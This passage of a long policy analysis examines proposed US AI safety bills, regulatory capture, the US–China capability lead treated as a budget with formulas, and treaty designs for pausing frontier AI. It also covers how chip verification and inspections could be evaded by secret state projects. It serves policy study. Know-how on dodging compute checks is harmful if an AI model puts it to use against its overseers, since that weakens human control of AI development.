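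On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand, but no new text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her version would also add audits and disclosure when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

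In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state laws. A power to block a model's release would not necessarily cover its training. By November, Cruz was hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

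The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from outside users the year before, which excludes models still in training because they have earned nothing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

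Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Under their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, companies would need federal authorisation to develop advanced models, and anyone who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency was in place. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026). Existing models do that, so the bill's reach depends heavily on how a regulator would combine this criterion with the others.

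These bills, like the antitrust exemption, will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the number needed to overcome a filibuster. Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in September. If he vetoed a bill and everyone voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. The election has improved the prospects for federal rules, but a power to stop training in 2027 would probably need either Trump's consent or substantial Republican support.

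### Capture by the industry

A regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees, which Carlsmith names as one of the problems to solve. The AI industry is unusually well placed to influence its regulator because it employs many of the experts the regulator would need. Even in aviation, often the model for AI regulation, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

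In September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for mandatory independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet these demands. It would require audits and let a federal official set minimum requirements, but each company would write its own safety framework, and the annual audit would check whether the company had followed it. The company would also hire the auditor. Payment could not depend on the result, but an auditor that wanted to be rehired might still be lenient. A regulator that assigned the auditors and paid them from an industry levy would remove that incentive.

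The companies are also trying to influence the law. OpenAI supports the Obernolte–Trahan bill and was open to the Senate proposal, Asianet Newsable reported in September. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has given members of Congress. The draft's definition of catastrophe is similar to that in the FRONTIER Act. But under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the department would issue the order itself and the company could then challenge it. Anthropic would benefit from the harder procedure because it is one of the companies the government might want to stop, but a judge is also a safeguard against an abusive government.

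Regulatory capture is a bigger problem for the risk ceiling than for the simpler options. Officials who want to help a company can always choose the lower of two risk estimates, and outsiders would find it hard to prove bias. Officials would have more trouble explaining why a company that must use 70% of its compute to serve customers was using only 40%.

### Misuse against a disfavoured company

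A government could also use a safety law to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown based on compute is less open to this abuse, because the same percentages apply to every company. Safety cases leave more to officials' judgement, so a hostile administration could find fault with one company's case and pass a similar one from its competitor.

The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. The Secretary would have to give reasons in writing, name the conditions for lifting the order, and justify it at a quick hearing if the company asked for one. The company could then go to court, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. These protections help a company that the government has wrongly stopped, but they do much less if it wrongly spares one, because there is then no order to challenge.

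Favouritism of that kind is a realistic concern. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. The investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, but the FRONTIER Act would give his office the power to decide which developers have to stop. The case for an independent regulator doesn't depend on whether the suspicion about Lutnick is correct.

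### Regulators that are too slow

AI development may also move faster than officials can. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules, and the largest developers would not have to hire a verification organisation until at least a year after the first one was licensed. If the bill became law in March 2027 and everything went to plan, that duty would start around September 2028. The organisations would then have to report at least every six months, but a company that trains a frontier model every three months could finish two in that time. Under AI Futures Project's forecasts, coding could be fully automated before the first report.

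The harm from a slow regulator depends on whether companies can continue while it decides. Under licensing, companies need approval before they train, so a delay mainly wastes their time and money and reduces the country's lead over foreign rivals. Under an emergency power, companies can continue until the government orders them to stop, so a delay can put people at risk while officials gather evidence.

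Embedded assessors would help under either system, because they could follow a training run as it happened instead of waiting for a report. AI Futures Project wants the government to choose and vet them in advance, decide what they may see, and practise checking how companies use their compute. The government could also impose the temporary pause first, since a pause needs almost no preparation, and set up the more complicated rules during it.

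## How long national restraint lasts against a foreign rival

A national slowdown can last only as long as the country's lead, unless its government is willing to fall behind. The time this gives the United States depends on the size of its lead, how much the law slows American developers, and how fast Chinese developers advance.

### The lead as a budget

A simple illustration treats the lead as a budget that restraint uses up. Let *L* be the lead in months of progress at full speed. Let *p* be the restrained country's pace and *q* the rival's, both as fractions of full speed, so *p* is 0 during a complete halt and 1 without any slowdown. Each month the restrained country makes *p* months of progress and the rival makes *q*, so the lead shrinks by *q* − *p*. If *q* is larger than *p*, the rival draws level after

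*L*/(*q* − *p*) months.

At full speed, the country would have made a month of progress in each of those months instead of *p*. The delay it has gained is therefore

*L*(1 − *p*)/(*q* − *p*) months.

If the rival runs at full speed, *q* is 1 and the delay equals *L*, whatever *p* is. With an eight-month lead, a complete halt lasts eight months. A slowdown to half speed lasts 16 months, but each month delays development by only half a month, so the total delay is also eight months. A milder law means the rival takes longer to catch up, but it doesn't delay dangerous AI any more than a halt does.

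The country can use each month of its lead only once, so a slowdown today may leave less for the stage when models are most dangerous. No sensible government would plan to use the whole lead. If it keeps two months in reserve, an eight-month lead allows a six-month halt. The government also has to know how large its lead is. If it halts for eight months when its lead is only four, it ends up four months behind.

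### What copying changes

China would probably slow down if the United States stopped, because its developers would have no new American models and algorithms to copy. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. This implies a *q* between about 0.33 (4/12) and 0.67 (8/12), so the group's estimate fits very different views of how well China would do on its own.

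Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that copying through distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If they are right, *q* is closer to 1, and an eight-month lead lasts closer to eight months than to a year.

Better protection against theft and distillation would lower *q*. The table shows how much delay an eight-month lead would then allow.

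| Rival's pace (*q*) | US halts (*p* = 0) | US at quarter speed (*p* = 0.25) | US at half speed (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.67 | 12 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 24 months | No limit, lead stays the same |
| 0.4 | 20 months | 40 months | No limit, lead grows |

These figures are based on a fixed *q*, which may make mild slowdowns look better than they are. At half speed, American companies would still produce models and ideas worth copying. Suppose *q* falls in a straight line from 1, when the United States runs at full speed, to 0.67, when it stops. At half speed, *q* would then be about 0.83 and China would catch up after 24 months. The delay would be 12 months, the same as from a halt. To get the 24 months of delay in the table, the United States would need security good enough to keep *q* at 0.67 while its companies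 kept working at half speed.

The right protection depends on the law. Distillation works on any model companies sell to the public. Under the nine-month age limit, for example, American companies could keep selling their newest models, so Chinese developers could keep distilling them. Thieves can also reach internal models, and a theft can remove part of the lead at once. If one theft closes four months of an eight-month gap, a halt with *q* at 0.67 gains six months instead of 12.

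A national law therefore sets *p*, and measures against copying lower *q*. Controls on chip exports can lower *q* further, but it would stay well above zero because Chinese researchers would still have their own ideas and some chips. The lead stops shrinking only when *q* is no higher than *p*. A country acting alone can reach that point by letting its companies go as fast as the rival, which at a *q* of 0.67 means slowing them by only a third. To slow them much more and still stay ahead indefinitely, it needs something that binds the rival, such as a limit on both sides. AI Futures Project similarly expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so if China does not restrain itself, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

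### How large the lead is

Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models count the months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of an older American one of similar ability. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI measured ability with a method from exam research, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method assumes that a model is more likely to solve a task the more its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

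On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it appeared to match American models only two months older. CAISI had fixed its list of tests beforehand, and some were not public, so developers had less chance to train for them. On PortBench, an unpublished set of programming tasks, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one mathematics competition, both scored 96%.

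The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks, including one on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was closer to the frontier on the short tasks than on the long attacks, but AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the same model's hacking and general ability.

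The research group Epoch AI first used its general capabilities index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* lists later findings on narrower tests.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average since January |
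| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed ones, hacking only | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 6–7 months |

It is hard to tell from these figures whether the gap is growing, because the tests and models differ. CAISI saw it widening in May, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that it had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, Tom's Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine months, as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American ones defend themselves better against distillation. It relied partly on Epoch's October figure, which it described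 as a gap in intelligence, although Epoch measured only hacking.

Some other measures suggest that China has already caught up. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model beat the best American ones in a test of front-end coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the two government institutes' tests of the same model, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

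Percentages are even less useful for a budget in months, because they don't show how long China would need to close the gap. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence arrived at that figure in October because DeepSeek's latest model had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's 83.4. In late November, the best Chinese model was 28% behind on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Public tests may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, though outside providers may have run the open models badly in the private ones.

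None of these estimates measures a national lead directly. Open models and Chinese models are different groups, since OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models and Alibaba keeps some closed. Estimates based on release dates also leave out the models that companies keep for internal research, which matter most in a race to automate that research. The scores are uncertain too. In May, Epoch gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

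More fundamentally, these gaps were measured while followers could copy American work, so they don't show how fast followers would move without it. Four to eight months is still a reasonable range for planning, but a careful government would plan around the low end. If it halted for a year, assuming an eight-month lead and a *q* of 0.67, but the lead was really four months, China would catch up six months into the halt.

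### The case that restraint hands China the race

Opponents of national restraint can argue that this budget is small. A few months may not be enough to make a dangerous system safe, and using them up would leave the United States with no lead during the most dangerous stage of development. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is that close. Officials might also misjudge the gap and notice their mistake only after China had pulled ahead.

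Such a mistake is more frightening because of what the winner might gain. If advanced AI gives its owner decisive military and economic power, a country that loses the lead for a few months might never regain it, and an authoritarian government could use that power to entrench itself permanently. Someone who fears this sets *u*, the value of the rival's order in the earlier game, close to zero, and may accept a high risk from American AI to avoid that order. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, treats the lead as a hard limit. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow by more than their lead.

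President Trump made a similar case on CBS in November 2026. He said that if the United States did not have the technology, China would, and this "would put us at an unbelievable disadvantage", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he called the risks manageable and didn't "mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position". His claim that China had no guardrails is wrong about AI products, because China requires security assessments before many public releases. It is closer to the truth about training, since neither country's published rules require approval for it.

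Trump also put China about a year behind, according to Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). That lead is longer than most of the tests suggest, and it weakens his case for avoiding any slowdown. A 12-month lead would allow 12 months of delay if China ran at full speed and 18 months at a *q* of 0.67.

David Sacks, by contrast, argued against slowing down because the US lead was shrinking. After the release of Kimi K3, he said the United States could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Someone who accepts both arguments will never find a good time to slow down, because they will see any lead as either too valuable to give up or too small to risk.

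### Replies to the objection

AI Futures Project answers that the United States can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. If restraint ends in time, the United States uses up its lead but does not lose the race, so the objection is much stronger against a permanent slowdown than a temporary one. But this reply depends on the government noticing that China is catching up and getting US companies moving again quickly. During a halt with *q* at 0.67, noticing three months late reduces the lead by two months.

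A government could also abandon a slowdown too soon. If an American slowdown had been in force in July, the excitement over Kimi K3 might have ended it, although government testers had just found another Chinese model to be six months behind American ones. Officials would do better to decide in advance which tests they will rely on, and to include some that developers can't see. Tests of released models would still miss a secret Chinese project, and it is not publicly known how well American intelligence could detect one.

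China might also slow down without an agreement, because its leaders don't want to lose control of AI either. If *q* fell to *p*, the American lead would stop shrinking. AI Futures Project thinks such informal reciprocity could lead to an explicit agreement, and that experience with domestic rules would help the United States run one. The two governments show some sign of sharing this concern. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also said they would keep competing, and neither measure limits the pace of development. It is unknown whether China would follow an American slowdown, so a plan that depends on it needs a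 date by which the United States will look for evidence that China is slowing and decide what to do next.

American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state's spies, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may steal it almost immediately afterwards. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could have a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI if it slowed its research and improved its security faster.

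Suppose the United States has an eight-month lead and needs a year to secure its models. If it races and China steals the best model at the end of that year, the lead might fall to one month. If it runs at half speed for the year and *q* is 0.83, the lead falls to four months, but China can no longer close the rest by theft. Slowing down leaves the United States further ahead in this example, which assumes that China steals nothing important during the year and that the new security works. RAND thinks the strongest security is not yet possible. Stolen weights would also be less useful to a country without enough chips to run them. The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on facts about American security and Chinese espionage that outsiders can't check.

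There is more evidence on defences against distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This would make sense if Chinese developers can copy only the skills that American companies let the public use. But a few reports about individual companies can't establish how far *q* would fall across the country.

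Abiri argues that a country doesn't have to give up regulation to win. He says that leads in AI don't last, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in 13 months. If a rival soon has the same capabilities, gaining a few months doesn't justify weaker safeguards. But a country with a short-lived lead can also slow down only a little before losing it. Abiri adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. This is a good defense of rules on testing or incident reports, which may hardly affect *p*, but not of a rule meant to lower *p*.

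Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, thinks Americans exaggerate the threat by treating every Chinese strength as a lead in AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, which weakens the claim that China has more data. Qian argues that talent and electricity would matter little during a slowdown shorter than the American lead. These facts are easier to check than China's intentions and give some reason to expect a *q* below 1, but they don't show that the lead is long.

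She also complains that nobody she asked in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. Several people told her they wanted tighter export controls and less distillation first, so that the country would feel comfortable slowing down later. Without a target, requiring a sufficient lead first can justify putting off restraint forever.

Once a government has decided how much delay it wants, it can use the lead-budget formula to set a target for its lead. For a delay of *D* months, the lead must be at least *D*(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), plus a reserve. A one-year halt with *q* at 0.67 needs eight months, which the United States may already have. A two-year halt needs 16 months, twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. Cutting *q* to 0.33 would reduce that to eight months, but China would then have to progress at a third of full speed for two years.

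## Agreements between rival states

If the United States and China both paused AI development, an eight-month American lead would still be eight months when they started again. But neither government will hold back for long unless it can tell whether the other is doing the same.

### A ban, an audit or a slower climb

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both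 on site. Smaller runs would need no permission, and companies could keep using their existing models.

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the level in the FRONTIER Act. It would have outlawed DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a low compute limit. They expect the halt to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades.

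The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body could tighten a limit for 30 days without the council's approval, but after that both countries would have to agree. The limit has to fall as algorithms improve, so either country could make it useless by refusing to lower it. Either country could also block a surprise inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because the council must approve each inspection by consensus. The draft relies on both countries' intelligence services to make up for this.

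A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving in order to race would hardly do this willingly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

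*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and draws on them to propose a "conditional" treaty that would allow more development. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

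In this design, the threshold only determines which developers need an audit, so its exact level matters less than in a ban. That helps because the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The audits matter much more, and Scholefield and colleagues admit that testing is an immature science that cannot certify a model as safe. They cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. He wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe.

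The FRONTIER Act raises the same question of who bears the burden of proof. Between rivals, if the burden is on the developer, the other side's auditors could also block its work by never accepting its evidence. The review names existing institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and China is unlikely to let a network of America and its allies decide when Chinese companies must stop.

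AI Futures Project published its own design, Plan A, in July 2026 as a detailed scenario called *AI 2040*. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the first stage, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country would publicly declare its compute, and the whole world would stop training new models while governments negotiated the next one. Checks would probably ensure that chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

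Development would then resume at roughly its historical pace. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, the deal would prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research. Data centres that train frontier models would have to publish the models' architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers could stay private. Companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, so no single project could build an overwhelming lead.

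| | Halt treaty | Conditional treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval above 10²² | Audits above a compute threshold | Pause on all new training, then slow progress |
| Main checks | Chip tracking, inspectors, limits on research | Audits of models, security and management | Declared compute, devices in rivals' data centres, published research |
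| Enforcement | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | Safety institutes can order a pause | Destruction of compute added since the deal |
| When development resumes | After a long record of successful alignment research | When the risks are acceptable | In stages, towards superintelligence around 2040 |

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would let chips accumulate while holding back the software that runs on them, creating the overhang described earlier. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed it. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without the deal. If it would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster race couldn't make things much worse. But if it had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a shortage of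 compute would have kept progress gradual, a failed deal could make that chance much higher.

The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which all compute that either side has added since signing the deal is destroyed if the deal breaks down. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or both could build their new data centres where the other side can reach them. A country that broke the deal would then lose the hardware it needed to profit from doing so.

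Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. Five years into the deal, there would be 32 times as many chips. If the deal then collapsed and the mechanism destroyed all the new chips, both sides would return to their original stock. If it destroyed only 90% of them, about four times the original stock would remain, and the race would restart with more compute than before. The surviving chips might also belong mostly to one side, and a government that expected to be that side could gain by triggering the collapse. The mechanism therefore has to be about equally reliable at destroying each side's chips, and each government has to be confident that the other can't secretly disable it.

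The halt treaty deals with the same danger by limiting the stock of chips. Its council could cap annual production so that nobody accumulates enough for a quick breakout. This is simpler, but it gives up some of the economic benefit of running existing models on more chips, which is one of Plan A's attractions.

Plan A also leaves open how the parties would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has a lot of detail on making compute visible but "no actual decision procedures". If, after three years, American officials thought the next step was safe and Chinese officials didn't, knowing where all the chips are wouldn't settle the disagreement. Giving each side a veto would risk permanent deadlock, while letting one side proceed over the other's objection would undermine the reason for having a deal.

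### What one state can check in another

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and it is hard to hide the chips, the buildings that house them or the electricity they use. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips as they were produced. TSMC is Taiwanese, and Taiwan's disputed status complicates inspections, but Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), even though it isn't a party to the NPT. China's emerging chip industry would need inspectors too.

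Existing chips are harder to find. Governments would compare owners' declarations with sales records, power consumption, satellite images and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, even if those are a shrinking share of the total.

In a data centre that inspectors know about, cameras and measurements of power and heat give some indication of what the chips are doing. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared job to check the result. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much more traffic between chips than running one, so slow network cables could restrict a data centre to running finished models. Under Plan A, as described in an essay from Algorism, each power would install devices in the other's facilities to enforce the pause. But this technology isn't ready, and Astral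 Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that it is one to two years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site all the time or the chips would have to stay off.

The halt treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its theoretical speed, it would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, the threshold for requiring approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. A small group could therefore train a modest model without permission but could not easily train a large one. The greater risk is that someone links many small clusters, so the treaty would also prohibit research on training across scattered sites.

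Some critics of Plan A object that governments could find all the chips only by spying on everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this. The reply is fair for chips, because few individuals own data-centre hardware. But Carlsmith thinks that ruling out secret research with high confidence, even within one country, would require a frightening surveillance apparatus, much worse than what chip controls require.

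Algorithmic improvements may start with a few people and some ordinary computers. The halt treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and would check compliance through interviews, informants and auditors placed in high-risk organisations. Its drafters estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical, so intelligence services could plausibly track the most important of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort, but concede that a small team trying a different approach to AI might escape detection.

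AI that can do research makes this worse. The drafters focused their treaty on training and left inference mostly alone because they thought the models existing at the time couldn't obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. But AI now speeds up research considerably, as METR found at Anthropic, so an inspector who confirms that a data centre is only running finished models can no longer conclude that it isn't helping to design the next one. Plan A's opening pause has the same gap if it relies on checks that only distinguish inference from training. To close the gap, inspectors would have to look at what the models are doing, which is more intrusive and may expose customers' private data.

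### How long a compute limit holds

Suppose a leader stops completely while a violator with a tenth of its compute keeps improving its algorithms in secret. Let *f* be the violator's compute as a fraction of the leader's, and let *g* be the factor by which algorithms become more efficient each year. The violator can match the leader's frozen capability when *f* × *gᵗ* = 1, which happens after

*t* = ln(1/*f*)/ln(*g*) years.

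With *f* at 0.1 and *g* at 3, this is about 2.1 years.

The rate of 3 is rounded from the estimate by Ho and colleagues mentioned earlier, a halving every eight months, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their confidence interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The higher rates in the table are assumptions that show what would happen if AI tools sped up algorithmic research.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Parity with 10% of the leader's compute | Parity with 1% |
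|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 2.8x | Their central estimate | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 3x | Rounded estimate used in the halt treaty | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5.3x | Fast end of their interval | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 6x | Research 1.6 times as fast as at 3x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16x | Research 2.5 times as fast | 10 months | 20 months |
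| 60x | Research 3.7 times as fast | 7 months | 13 months |

A violator could have 10% of the leader's compute even if inspectors find nearly every chip. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A would account for 98.5% of the world's chips. If the largest developer had 15% of the world's chips, the missing 1.5% would equal a tenth of its compute. If a single project controlled all the missing chips, verification could therefore hold for only about two years at the 3x rate.

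Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because the historical rate reflects a large, open field in which thousands of people publish results and run expensive experiments. A secret project would have fewer researchers, less compute for experiments and fewer new papers to learn from. Carlsmith expects the rate to fall if a pause significantly reduces this work. If the secret project's research went at a quarter of the usual speed, a yearly gain of 3x would fall to about 1.3x, and reaching parity would take more than eight years. The violator may also start with worse algorithms than the leader, which would add time.

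However, the violator could use AI to replace the missing researchers, or make a lucky discovery. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. One discovery of that size would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to a factor of about 1.4, which ordinary progress at 3x a year would eliminate in about four months. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps because they might come with little warning, while steady progress would give governments time to see that the treaty was failing.

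A treaty that controls only compute would also have to tighten its limits every year to stay effective, because training is becoming more efficient. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ operations would produce after two years what a run of 10²⁴ produces now. The unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would then need about five months to produce the same result, instead of four years. If the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually be dangerous too.

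Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing anyone from building catastrophic AI for at least a few years and perhaps a fair bit longer, but he has serious doubts about decades. The arithmetic supports his conclusion, which also depends on how far today's models are from dangerous ones. Catching up with the leader's frozen model is harmless if that model is harmless, but if countries stop just short of a dangerous capability, a violator that catches up has much less left to do. This is a reason to stop earlier, and it counts against Bostrom's preference for pausing only after AGI exists.

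Other countries also limit how long a bilateral deal can last. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to get nearly every other country to join by offering access to chips and, where necessary, imposing sanctions.

### Why approval is harder between states

A national regulator can hire neutral staff to read safety cases, but an international body would struggle to find any. Most people who understand frontier training well enough to judge it come from countries with an interest in the result, and some might secretly work for a rival government. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it shows such a body will reach China immediately.

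A leak would also weaken the agreement. Suppose an inspector learns of a method that cuts the compute needed for training to a third, and passes it to a hidden project that has 10% of the leader's compute. At 3x a year, the project then needs about 1.1 years to reach parity instead of 2.1. So the evidence that one country's next step is safe could help the other country cheat. Forbidding inspectors to copy files doesn't prevent this, because a good idea may be short enough to remember.

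If everybody published their methods, inspectors would have nothing left to steal. Plan A adopts a version of this for training centres, in the hope that open research will also speed up safety work and expose dangerous practices. But the leading country would have to give up its algorithmic advantage, which could be much of its lead. Carlsmith thinks that country's national security officials would find this very hard to accept. Publication would also help hidden projects and countries outside the deal, so it makes most sense if chip verification is very good or if spies would have obtained the secrets anyway.

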